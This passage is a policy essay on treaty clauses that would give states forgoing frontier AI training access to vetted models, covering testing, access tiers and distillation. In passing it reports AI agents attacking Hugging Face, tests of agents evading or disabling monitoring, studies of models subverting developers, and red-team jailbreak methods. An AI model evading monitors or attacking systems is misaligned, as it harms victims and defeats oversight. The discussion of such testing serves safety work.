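Neither correction would help a restraining state much. In every version the United States can block a decision, because everyone else together falls short of two-thirds. The draft also doesn't say whether countries start in good standing, which determines what a blocked decision does. If a country is in good standing until a vote removes it, the United States can protect a friend that has broken the rules. If a country must first be voted in, the United States can keep out one that has followed the rules, which is much worse for a state that has already given up its training programme. The other recipients also have a stake in the outcome, because they divide the reserved equity among themselves and each gets a larger share when a populous country loses its standing.

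The draft contains a better model for this decision. Forethought would have an expert committee settle any doubt about whether AGI has arrived. A similar committee could determine whether a country had trained above the limit, and the founders would vote only on the consequences. A supplier might object that evidence about secret training runs often comes from intelligence services, which are reluctant to share it with committees. That is a real difficulty, but a state deciding whether to give up its own programme would have good reason to prefer the committee.

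### What governments traded for access in 2026

Governments discussed access to American models in 2026 without asking anyone to give up frontier training. The closest thing to an access clause was an idea raised at the G7 summit in Evian-les-Bains in June. Washington had just ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its most advanced systems, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Delegates talked, mainly with US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, about an exemption for selected "trusted partners", according to diplomats quoted by The Jerusalem Post in *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. One diplomat said the partners could be countries or companies. The reported purpose was stronger cyber defence against rivals such as China.

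President Macron of France expected progress within weeks. According to Japan Today, he argued that wider access was in America's own interest, because nobody would buy American AI that might be shut off at any moment. But in their joint statement, the leaders only asked officials to assess the effects of frontier AI on financial stability, productivity and jobs. Another diplomat had said beforehand that no statement on the scheme was expected, according to The Straits Times' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models*.

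The immediate pressure eased on 30 June, when Anthropic announced that the US government had lifted the restrictions (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). There is no public sign that the G7 then adopted the scheme or formally dropped it. In July, Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) still described only "attempts" to negotiate a scheme.

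Allies went back to bargaining case by case. Information Age's *Australia regains Anthropic's Fable AI but not Mythos* reported that Australia regained access to Fable, while only certain American organisations initially regained access to Mythos. Axios's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that the European Union was still negotiating with Anthropic at the start of July for access to Mythos, and that the US Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again. A United Arab Emirates official told Axios that the process should include trusted partners instead of imposing controls on them.

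The phrase "trusted partner" remained in use in a White House programme that gives selected companies early access to the most advanced models. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reported that places in the programme were among the most sought after in corporate America and that outsiders were confused about it. The programme doesn't appear to be what the G7 delegates had in mind.

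Even a close ally with a specialised reason for access could not rely on getting it. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, until US officials had reviewed the models. Anthropic did not provide Mythos 5.1, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. The administration had reversed the request by 11 October, if the Telegraph report cited in The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* is right. Nothing in these accounts suggests that Britain's conduct had changed in between. Under a treaty test of good standing, even a flawed one, a state would at least know what it had to do.

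Pax Silica is more formal but offers less access. The US State Department launched this group in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, minerals and energy for AI. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* reports that its members included 24 countries, the European Union and Taiwan by the end of its June 2026 summit. It also notes the criticism that the group is non-binding and centred on the United States. Canada, a founding member in Forethought's plan, was not included.

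Ten of its participants, including the United States, Japan, India and Britain, signed a further declaration in San Francisco on 15 November. They agreed to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology and to protect the ports, power supplies and networks behind it, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Tseng adds that they will help enforce one another's rules on sensitive technology and that one of five proposed working groups covers the adoption of AI. The reported terms include neither a right to use any model nor a limit on training one.

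In June, membership of Pax Silica did not give governments access to the models whose supply chain they were helping to secure. The order against Anthropic covered all foreign nationals, including those of Japan, Australia and South Korea, which had been members from the beginning. The European Union joined on 25 June, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), while the order was still in force.

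The American AI Exports Program is the most commercial of the three. According to Mondaq, a legal news service, groups of companies assemble complete packages of chips, data systems, models, security and applications, and the US government promotes the approved ones to public and private buyers abroad. The companies can also get faster export licence reviews and referrals for federal finance. Foreign companies may take part unless they come from, or are controlled from, a country of concern, currently China. The Secretary of Commerce decides whether a package serves the national interest. A package meets the American content test if at least 51 per cent of its hardware, by value, comes from the United States.

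Under this programme, a proposal is stronger if it targets a market where buyers are choosing between American and Chinese technology. A country therefore attracts a better offer by having another supplier, and gains nothing by promising not to build its own models. The packages also include chips, so a buyer could end up better able to train models than before.

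## How a model is tested and cleared for sharing

Even a state in good standing would receive only vetted models, so whoever controls the tests largely determines how much the promise of access is worth. The published drafts contain no clearance procedure, but one would probably need five steps. The table shows who would have the information and the power at each step if the parties negotiated nothing better than current practice.

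| Step | Who holds the information | Who can block sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own tests | The developer | The developer |
| Review by the supplying state | The developer and the state's security agencies | The supplying state |
| Tests by an international or recipient body | The developer, and the testers as far as it lets them look | Nobody, unless the treaty gives the testers that power |
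| Release decision | The developer and the supplying state | Either of them |
| Retesting when a flaw appears | Whoever finds the flaw | The developer or the supplying state |

### Could a present model pass?

The preamble to Forethought's treaty text calls for safe, secure and beneficial AGI, and defines all three terms. "Beneficial" concerns what the technology does for people and society, so clearance tests would mainly check safety and security. A model is "safe" if developers have tested it extensively to minimise the risk of losing control of it, and if it can't help rogue actors carry out catastrophic plans, such as developing a novel bioweapon. It is "secure" if nobody can steal it, even through a cyberattack by a state, and nobody can realistically alter it to make it unsafe.

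The testing requirement is easy to meet because the definition sets no acceptable level of risk, so a company could satisfy it by testing a great deal, whatever the results. The other requirements are close to absolute, and testing can't prove that a model meets them. If a team spends a month trying to get bioweapon advice out of a model and fails, another team, or the same team with more time, might still succeed.

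Theft is just as hard to rule out. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks it "entirely possible" that the Chinese government is already stealing weights from American companies. He doesn't show that it is, but under Forethought's wording the possibility alone is a problem. An open-weight model could meet Forethought's definition only if every altered version of it were also harmless.

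Taken literally, the definitions would probably exclude every current frontier model and allow only much weaker ones, which would give states little reason to sign. A clause could instead define a pass by how long testers have, how much of the model they can examine, and how often it may fail. This would leave some risk, but the parties could at least agree on whether a model had passed.

### The developer's own tests

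Most testing still happens inside the companies. Testers send a model harmful requests to check whether it refuses, and specialists called red teams try to get round its safeguards with role-play, misleading instructions and repeated questioning, as Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes. OpenAI adds expert reviews under its Preparedness Framework. In October 2026 it described testing its monitoring systems on recorded and simulated incidents, including attempts by AI agents to evade or disable the monitoring.

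In a paper of 13 November, Anthropic warned that single-prompt tests can mislead, because a model may refuse a dangerous request at first and then answer it once the user has gradually changed the context. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by the British defence think tank RUSI, developers also concede that many tests use harmless stand-ins for the dangerous task and that the results depend on the software around the model. A state that had agreed not to build its own models would therefore learn little from the scores alone. It would also need the questions, the software and the number of attempts, which the developer holds.

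### Review by the supplying state

An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 added a government review. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026), the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had 60 days to develop classified benchmarks for advanced cyber capabilities. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director, working with other officials, decides which models are covered, according to eWeek's *Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking to Vet Powerful AI Models*.

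Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains that developers may submit their most advanced models for review before release, and that the government then has 30 days to review them. An earlier version of the order, which the White House held back over concerns about competitiveness, allowed 90 days.

On paper, a developer can decline, since the order disclaims any new "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" (quoted in Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*). But the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) considers the order voluntary only "in form" because of the institutions it sets up.

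The government didn't wait for those institutions. In June the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 over an alleged flaw. Fortune (2026) reported on 29 July that OpenAI later had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers after officials assessed its capabilities. The voluntary framework was not due until 1 August, according to Latham & Watkins (2026).

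Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) write in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that both restrictions ended within weeks through informal negotiations. They cite legal scholars who consider this kind of regulation less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute. Third Way, a think tank that wants mandatory vetting, says a government veto over new models is already "the status quo", and the events of that summer support that description.

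The American review would be a poor basis for an access clause. Its benchmarks measure cyber capabilities, so a model could do well on them and still fail the bioweapon part of Forethought's definition. The threshold is also classified, so a restraining state couldn't tell whether a model had failed the test or been withheld for political reasons. RUSI contrasts this with the European Union's AI Act, which gives the EU's AI Office published powers to demand documents, evaluate general-purpose models and appoint independent experts. However, the companies are reluctant to be open with the office because it is a regulator.

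A clause under which China supplied the models would have a different weakness, because China has no central body for testing them, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* in the Slovenian newspaper *Delo*. Some government agencies lack the technical skill, and many of the best experts work in private institutes with no authority to demand access. The government can easily block a release, though, and it has sent officials into laboratories to discuss limits on the most advanced models.

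### Who else could test

Suppliers would prefer to run the tests in their own countries, mainly because of secrecy and expertise. Giving any outsider deep access to a model creates another way for its weights to leak, and a detailed report on how the model carried out an attack could help someone repeat it. Third Way also wants evaluators to consult intelligence agencies, whose information may change the verdict on a model. No supplier would readily share such information with a body that has dozens of member states.

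The argument from expertise is weaker, because a country can evidently become good at testing frontier models without building them. British developers released only one notable model in 2025, while American developers released 59, according to Stanford AI Index figures that Delo cites. But Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has an annual budget of nearly $90 million, about six times that of the main American testing centre. Thirty restraining states could fund an institute of that size for about $3 million a year each, though hiring the staff would be harder than raising the money.

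AISI's work on Claude Mythos Preview shows what such an institute can contribute. AISI has models attack mock computer networks, called cyber ranges, from beginning to end. According to Logan Graham of Anthropic, quoted in thezvi's *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, Mythos Preview was the first model to solve both of AISI's ranges, including one called Cooling Tower that no earlier model had solved. Graham heads Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected organisations access to the model for cyber defence.

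The result measures the model's ability, but it doesn't determine whether the model should be shared. A treaty body could treat it as a reason to withhold Mythos Preview from everyone, or to get it quickly to the people who defend power grids. The parties would have to decide beforehand what a given score means for sharing.

AISI can also test only the models that others let it test. Granados Hernández, a fellow at the Center for European Policy Analysis, considers London the best place for an independent appraisal because the US and the EU both respect the institute. The White House still asked companies in September to withhold new models from AISI. A treaty would therefore need to give a recipient state's institute the right to test.

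The depth of testing matters as much as who does it. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* recommends a shared vocabulary for describing evaluators' access. In black-box testing, evaluators send queries and read the answers. In white-box testing, they can also examine the model's internals, and grey-box testing lies in between. According to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), external evaluators often get limited access and little time, which makes their conclusions less reliable. The EU's code of practice entitles evaluators to "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term, and an access clause that used the same word would invite disputes over its meaning.

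Technology may solve part of the secrecy problem. Evaluators want to hide their questions from the developer, who could otherwise train a model to pass, while the developer wants to hide its weights. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes Google DeepMind staff as writing that, under one arrangement, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The collaboration behind the arrangement tried the method on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite but published no score. In an earlier demonstration with Anthropic and AISI, the group OpenMined used GPT-2, a model from 2019, and five rows of biology data that stood in for a confidential benchmark. The secure computation took just over a minute. An evaluation in which dozens of agents work for days is far more demanding, so a supplier could reasonably doubt that the method is ready.

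### Outside evaluators inside the companies

OpenAI began a more ambitious experiment on 16 November, when it announced that staff from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would assess its internal models. The terms fall short of the "employee-like access" that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a team of six will work within OpenAI for four months. The team will examine whether training gave the models a reason to subvert their developers' intentions, whether the models have tried to, and whether OpenAI would notice. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may then explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo can't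 publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

OpenAI can also withhold material for security or intellectual property reasons and choose which staff Apollo speaks to, according to Mother Jones (*OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

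Even on these terms, the programme gives outsiders more than they had in the summer, when two METR staff and a researcher from another organisation investigated how OpenAI's agents had come to attack the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Mother Jones reports that they got six days on site and had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents whose judgement they considered worse than a human's. The rule on redactions would be worth copying for a state that agrees not to build its own models, because the reader of a certificate would at least know that something was missing. But the published terms don't let the assessors stop a release.

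Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology makes the related objection that outside testers can't change a company's behaviour without other tools to back them up (*CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, Broadband Breakfast, 2026). The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan American bill that OpenAI supports, would embed evaluators in the laboratories, and she asks what happens when they find a problem.

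More than 100 researchers and others proposed minimum terms for evaluators in an open letter of 18 September, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to have editorial control, do no other significant business with frontier companies and accept no payment that depends on their findings. A treaty would need to extend these conditions to governments, since an evaluator funded by the supplying state could be independent of the company but not of the state.

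Martin and Kelly argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Just Security, 2026) that constraints on frontier development and deployment can be verified, reported and independently audited. If they are right, a state that agreed not to build its own frontier models could rely on auditors it had helped to choose instead of repeating every test itself.

### Giving an international body a say

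Under the treaty draft in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the international agency's officials would run the tests at its facilities or at data centres it monitors. The director-general could share details with governments or the public if this might be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. The tests are meant to show whether the treaty's limits need revising, not to clear models for sharing.

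*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a stronger arrangement. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee audits of models, security and company governance, and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Such a network has existed since November 2024, but it now focuses on the science of measurement, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

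Political support for an international role grew in September 2026. On 21 September, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which 22 leaders endorsed, including those of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa (Hindustan Times, 2026). They asked companies for mandatory testing before deployment and for independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. They also wanted countries in every region to have access to trusted evaluation capabilities. They asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when a model crosses a defined threshold.

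The call's request for evaluation capabilities is its most useful part for a state with no testers of its own. But the call is not binding and sets no thresholds, and an institution that convenes governments can't necessarily block a model. The United States and China, the most likely suppliers, did not sign the call, and neither did Britain, whose institute has the experience the others would need.

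### The release decision

At present the company that develops a model decides when to release it, though its government may pressure it. Forethought's proposed joint project would treat deployment as a major decision, which the United States could block. The draft doesn't specify whether that decision also covers selling a deployed model to non-members. If it doesn't, the United States could decide on those sales alone.

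If the supplier clears no model, perhaps for good reasons, a state that gave up its own programme gets nothing in return. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that he also proposed legislation that would let the American government block models that fail independent tests. Such a law might make the models safer, but it would also make the supplying state's informal veto a legal one.

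A supplier that controls the safety standard could fail a safe model to keep an advantage, or pass a dangerous one to make a sale. Requiring the same published standard at home and abroad would partly address this. If the supplier's own companies could buy a model, recipients could buy it too, unless the supplier gave specific reasons to an independent panel. The last cleared model would stay available during the review, which would have a deadline. The 30 days in the American order are a precedent for this. These rules wouldn't help with a model that the supplier kept for its own government and never put on sale.

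### When a flaw appears later

Clearance can't be permanent, because what a model can do depends partly on the software that users attach to it. According to an Anthropic account cited by RUSI, a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model with custom software in late 2025 to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets. Tests of the model alone could easily have missed this ability. The draft in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* sets no time limit on the agency's power to require tests, so the agency could presumably order new ones after such a discovery. Forethought's text has no provision for retesting.

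A recipient would first have to hear about the flaw. Delo notes that no American federal law requires companies to report dangerous capabilities or safety incidents to the government. The White House accord on superintelligence commits them to finding and fixing safety problems but not to notifying regulators. The supplying state may therefore have nothing to pass on, even if the treaty requires it to share what it knows. It would have to promise in the treaty to enact a law that requires the companies themselves to report.

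The parties would also need a common scale for how serious a flaw is. The White House and Anthropic began working on one after their dispute in June, according to RUSI. A state that agreed not to build its own models would want to help develop the scale, because a flaw's rating could determine whether its ministries get a patch or lose access to the model.

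## Levels of access, from filtered queries to the model itself

A supplier can share a vetted model by answering queries over a network, handing over the weights, or using one of several arrangements in between. Researchers described these intermediate arrangements well before anyone proposed them for treaties. *Structured access* (2022) compared them to a keycard that opens only some rooms of a building. The paper's examples included OpenAI's GPT-3, which approved users could reach only through a web page or an API, and a Google image service that recognised only the faces of particular celebrities.

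*AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedures for Model Access Decisions* (2024) sorted access into four kinds: a chat window, an API that returns answers, an API that allows fine-tuning, and downloadable weights. The difference between a chat window and an API matters little to a state, but whether the supplier has relaxed the safeguards for a particular user and whose territory the model runs in matter more. Adding those two distinctions gives five tiers of access.

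| Tier | What the recipient can do | What the supplier can see | Whether the supplier can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Filtered API | Send queries and build software on the answers, except on restricted subjects | Queries and answers | Yes, at once |
| 2. API with fewer safeguards for approved users | The same, plus work on some restricted subjects | Queries, answers, and who is asking | Yes, for one user or for all |
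| 3. Fine-tuning on the supplier's machines | Adapt the model to a local language, legal system or set of records | All of the above, plus the recipient's training data | Yes; the adapted model goes too |
| 4. Copy hosted in the recipient's territory | The same as tiers 1 to 3, with shorter delays | Depends on who operates the host | Probably, if the supplier keeps a technical lock on the copy |
| 5. Possession of the weights | Run, alter and copy the model freely | Nothing, unless the recipient admits inspectors | No |

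### What a supplier can adjust within a tier

Two states on the same tier can still receive very different access. *Sharing the AI Windfall* (michel, 2024), an Effective Altruism Forum post about what the United States could offer other states without losing its lead, lists settings that a supplier can vary. The supplier can share a general model or a narrow one built for, say, healthcare. It can choose an older generation, filter the answers, and limit the model's speed or the number of copies that run at once. It can monitor use closely or only audit it occasionally, and keep or give up the power to cut off access. It can also decide how much to disclose about how the model works.

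If a treaty promises only a tier of access, most of these settings could make that access much less useful. Speed is the easiest to overlook. Suppose a tax office wants a model to read ten million letters, and the supplier limits it to one letter per second. The job would take almost four months, even though the supplier has provided the model and tier it promised. A narrow model is easier to test than a general one, but a state that has given up building its own general models would probably consider a narrow one a poor exchange.

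The same post distinguishes benefit-sharing, which leaves the balance of power roughly as it was, from power-sharing, which changes it. Monitored API access counts as benefit-sharing, while access to frontier weights or unmonitored use of the best models counts as power-sharing. michel suggests that a state asked to give up something as significant as its own advanced AI programme may want power-sharing. An access clause asks for that sacrifice but would usually offer the lower tiers of access in return. This is a problem for the few states with a serious programme to abandon, but a good API might be enough for the many that could never have afforded one.

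### The lower tiers in practice

The first two tiers differ little technically, as Anthropic's June 2026 releases show. Fable 5, which went on general sale, and Mythos 5, which did not, are the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's launch notice, separate AI systems called classifiers monitor Fable 5's traffic, and when they detect a request about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that this works as a safeguard because Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the riskiest requests. Mythos 5 has some of these safeguards lifted.

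The company reported that more than 95 per cent of Fable 5 sessions involved no diversion. That is an average over all customers, most of whom presumably never ask about viruses or network intrusions. At launch, Fable 5 diverted most requests about biology and chemistry, so a public health laboratory on tier 1 would have spent much of its day using Opus 4.8. The laboratory would have needed a clause that promised access for particular subjects, because a promise of access to a named model would not have helped it.

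The safeguards on tier 1 are also imperfect. Anthropic found no universal jailbreak (a trick that defeats all of a model's safeguards) in more than 1,000 hours of an external bug bounty, but Britain's AISI made progress towards one in a brief test. A supplier that offers tier 1 has to accept some chance that a determined user will gain tier 2 access.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) similarly sets out three levels of access and shows how each handles a publicly known software flaw. The default GPT-5.5 declines to write a working attack. For a verified defender, GPT-5.5 writes the attack and tests it on a practice server, but won't use it on a live target. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which is open to a smaller group, will also use it on a live target. OpenAI says it trained the first preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less, and doesn't expect it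 to beat GPT-5.5 on every cyber test. To move up a level, users must prove their identity and purpose and accept stricter account security and monitoring.

Companies rather than states decide who gets access. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for cyber defenders, grew to about 200 organisations in early June, and each new one had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first, according to 9to5Mac (2026). The expansion included organisations in India, Japan, France and Australia, among other countries, according to Business Today (2026), citing the Financial Times. But the governments of these countries had no right to access themselves, and if Anthropic admitted a country's largest telephone company but turned down its power grid operator, the government had nobody to appeal to.

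The supplying state also influences who gets access. When OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 in June, it limited access to a small group of "trusted partners" at the White House's request and told the government who they were, The National reported.

The European Union is an example of a large and friendly recipient. In May, *OpenAI plans to give EU access to latest ChatGPT model* (Newman and Figueiredo, 2026) reported that OpenAI planned to offer GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber to the European Commission's AI Office. By 5 June the company was also opening a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber to European governments, cyber agencies and vetted businesses, according to Tech Times' *OpenAI GPT-5.5-Cyber Reaches EU* (2026). The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got Mythos 5 only in September, three months after Anthropic's selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful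 model, three months later* (2026).

Two companies from one supplying state thus treated the same recipient differently. The Decoder concluded in *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* that the EU has an AI law and an office to apply it, but depends on companies to volunteer access. A supplying state that promised tier 2 in a treaty would need the legal power to make each of its developers provide it.

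In September, OpenAI at first held back the whole of GPT-6 Astra because it judged that the model could, in the right circumstances, find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that the first users were vetted organisations in Daybreak, OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, and that the company's chief executive promised everyone else access soon. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a specialised model for security researchers, which the company added in November and which has its own admission process through Daybreak. A recipient with full use of a supplier's general model could therefore still lack the specialised model its cyber agency most wants.

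Approval for tier 2 also did not guarantee continued access. Under the Commerce Department's order in June, a foreign organisation that had passed every check for Mythos 5 lost access to it, just as ordinary customers lost access to Fable 5.

### Fine-tuning and local hosting

Neither Anthropic's launch notice nor OpenAI's access table offers fine-tuning or a local copy of the restricted models, so the evidence for the higher tiers comes mostly from proposals.

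Fine-tuning is a higher level of access because the recipient changes the model itself. A justice ministry could upload twenty years of judgments in a language that commercial models handle badly. The supplier would train an adjusted version on its own machines and serve it through the API. The supplier would see the judgments as well as the queries, and if access ended, the ministry would keep its documents but lose the adjusted model.

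The supplier worries that fine-tuning can weaken the safeguards the model had when it passed its tests. Strictly speaking, a fine-tuned model is no longer vetted. A clause would need to provide for a shorter repeat test with a deadline, or every ministry's project would have to wait for the full testing procedure.

Belfield proposes a joint frontier project between the United States, its allies and leading companies, and describes two ways to deliver the finished model. Users in every participating country could query one central API, which is better for security. Or the project could send the weights to licensed public or private bodies in each country, which would fine-tune the model and offer their own domestic API. The second route might be more efficient and reduce delays, and he expects some participants to want the weights anyway.

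He compares it to a central enrichment plant that ships low-enriched uranium to power stations under international inspection. His International AI Agency would monitor the licensed hosts to make sure they don't copy the model or give it dangerous capabilities through fine-tuning.

Comparing model weights to uranium makes the inspectors' task look easier than it is. Inspectors can detect missing uranium by weighing the stock and checking it against the accounts, but copying a file leaves the original in place, so they would have to watch every network link, storage device and member of staff. Low-enriched uranium also needs much more enrichment before it can be used in a bomb, whereas stolen weights are ready to run.

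Every host is also another target for thieves. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third of five levels on a security scale from the research organisation RAND. A company at that level could probably stop criminal gangs or disloyal employees. Security may have improved since 2024. If, for illustration, thieves had a 2 per cent chance per year of stealing the weights from any one site, the chance of at least one theft across twenty independent sites would be about 33 per cent per year.

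Developers already accept some of this risk at home. According to TechRadar, OpenAI planned to offer Astra through Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services as well as its own, which presumably means running it in those companies' data centres. But both are American companies under American law, while a host abroad answers to another government, whose police can enter the data centre.

A supplier could prepare for that by encrypting the hosted weights and issuing keys that expire, so that seized machines would stop working when the current key ran out. Belfield describes a related lock that lets chips begin a large training run only after several parties have approved it cryptographically, and he warns that such features take time to develop. The lifetime of the key would largely determine how the two sides share the risk. A recipient with a one-day key would be barely safer than with an API,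 but a one-year key could let it keep its services running for up to a year after a quarrel, even if the supplier objected.

A state that promises only restraint would also need to secure its place in the order of access. Belfield models a joint project on the F-35 fighter programme, where partner countries fall into three tiers that reflect how much they paid, how much technology they receive and how early they get the aircraft. A state that offers restraint may contribute no money, so a project that ranked partners this way would put it last unless the treaty counted restraint as a contribution.

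### Security for one side, irrevocability for the other

A recipient is fully protected against a cut-off only if it holds usable weights and can run them on its own machines. But the supplier can't undo such a transfer if the recipient breaks its promise. Treaty wording can't remove this conflict, but it can set different compromises between the two sides, for example by using keys that expire.

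Weights given to a restraining state could also leak to others. *Democratising AI* (2023) recounts that Meta gave researchers the weights of its LLaMA model case by case, to prevent misuse, but a week later somebody had leaked them and anyone could download the model. A government would probably guard weights better than a scattered group of academics did, but the supplier still has to consider what would happen if they reached states that never signed.

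Possession also gives the recipient more than continuity of service. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists among the benefits of open weights that they spread the capacity to develop, evaluate and govern AI beyond a few powerful countries and laboratories, but says the benefits depend on whether the training data, code and documentation are also provided. The capacity to evaluate and govern AI would help a restraining state a great deal, but the state has agreed to limit its capacity to develop it. In *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025) include both technology transfer and the non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities among the pillars of their proposal, two aims that conflict at tier 5.

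However, a state can't use the weights without enough chips to run them, and the weights don't improve. A state that received weights in 2026 and lost its supplier in 2027 could keep using the model in its tax office, but it would fall further behind every year. A supplier also gives up much less by sharing the weights of an older model than those of the newest.

Access at tiers 1 and 2 is easy to withdraw, which makes it easier to offer but less valuable to the recipient. michel notes that revocable benefits need more credibility than irrevocable ones. After the events of June, an American promise of such access would need a lot of credibility.

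### Distillation

Even API access is not fully revocable, because the recipient keeps the answers it has received and can use them to train its own model without access to the original model's weights. Doing so skips much of the expensive work of discovering what good answers look like.

Anthropic says it has identified large-scale attempts to distil Claude to train competing models in authoritarian countries. When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request as part of such an attempt, the request goes to Opus 4.8, so the distiller learns from that model instead. The launch notice gives test results for the cyber safeguards but not for this one, so its effectiveness is hard to judge.

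Governments would be especially hard to screen. A tax office that sends millions of similar requests looks a lot like a customer trying to distill the model. The office may also have an innocent reason to train on the answers. For example, once a frontier model has sorted 100,000 letters by subject, the office could use them to train a small, cheap model to sort the rest. A ban on any training with the supplied model's outputs would outlaw this. A better rule would prohibit training general-purpose models on those outputs but allow narrow ones that the state registers.

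The state would also be responsible for its companies, and for anyone in the country who sells the model's collected answers to a laboratory abroad. Inspectors could look for breaches by comparing a new domestic model's test scores with the compute its developer declared. If the model scored close to the frontier after a small training run, inspectors would have reason to ask for an explanation, although a better training method could legitimately account for the scores.

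The clause should also specify what happens when the supplier suspects a breach. A classifier's flag is a statistical guess, and a supplier that could treat it as proof would have an easy pretext for ending supply. Anthropic's own method suggests the milder response of moving the suspected account to an earlier vetted model while someone independent examines the evidence.

Distillation is a weaker objection to access clauses than it first seems. Commercial customers can already attempt it, and a restraining state can download open-weight models without permission. Distillation could advance that state by roughly the gap between the best open model and the shared one, which Abecassis and colleagues put at more than six months. That gap may be worth protecting, but it doesn't justify refusing API access to a state that has given up frontier training.

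### A specimen tier schedule

The following schedule is an illustration. It comes from none of the published drafts, and its periods are placeholders.

1. Tier 1: The supplying state shall ensure that public bodies in a restraining state in good standing can query every vetted model on general sale, with the same safeguards and at the same speed as its domestic customers.
2. Tier 2: The restraining state may nominate bodies for access with fewer safeguards in a named field, such as cyber defence or biology. The supplier shall admit each nominee that meets its published security requirements within 30 days, or give its reasons to the review panel.
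3. Tier 3: Those bodies may fine-tune vetted models on the supplier's machines. The supplier shall use their data for no other purpose and shall complete any repeat safety test within 14 days.
4. Tier 4: After two years in good standing, the restraining state may ask for a hosted copy in its territory. Both states must approve the operator, and international inspectors shall check the host for copying and prohibited fine-tuning. Each key shall last 90 days.
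5. Tier 5: Nothing in this schedule obliges the supplying state to transfer model weights into the restraining state's possession.
6. Distillation: The restraining state shall not train a general-purpose model on the outputs of a shared model, and shall prevent anyone under its jurisdiction from doing so. It may train narrow models for public services if it registers them. If the supplier suspects a breach, it may move the account concerned to the previous vetted model until the review panel decides.

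## How far behind the frontier the shared model may be

A promise of API access, at any tier, doesn't specify how old the model may be. For states that can already buy from American companies, any capability lag would be worse than what they have now, because ordinary customers can use a new model the day it goes on general sale. A lag matters most when the companies don't serve a state, when a supplier keeps a model off the general market, or if suppliers later stop selling their best models abroad.

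### Four ways to write a lag

The simplest rule sets the gap in months. Under a 12-month rule, the recipient could use every vetted model that the supplier first used more than 12 months ago. A second rule sets the gap in model generations. A third sets it in test scores, so that the recipient gets any model that scores at least, say, 7 points below the supplier's best. A fourth sets an absolute ceiling and lets the recipient use any model below a stated level of capability, however far ahead the supplier gets.

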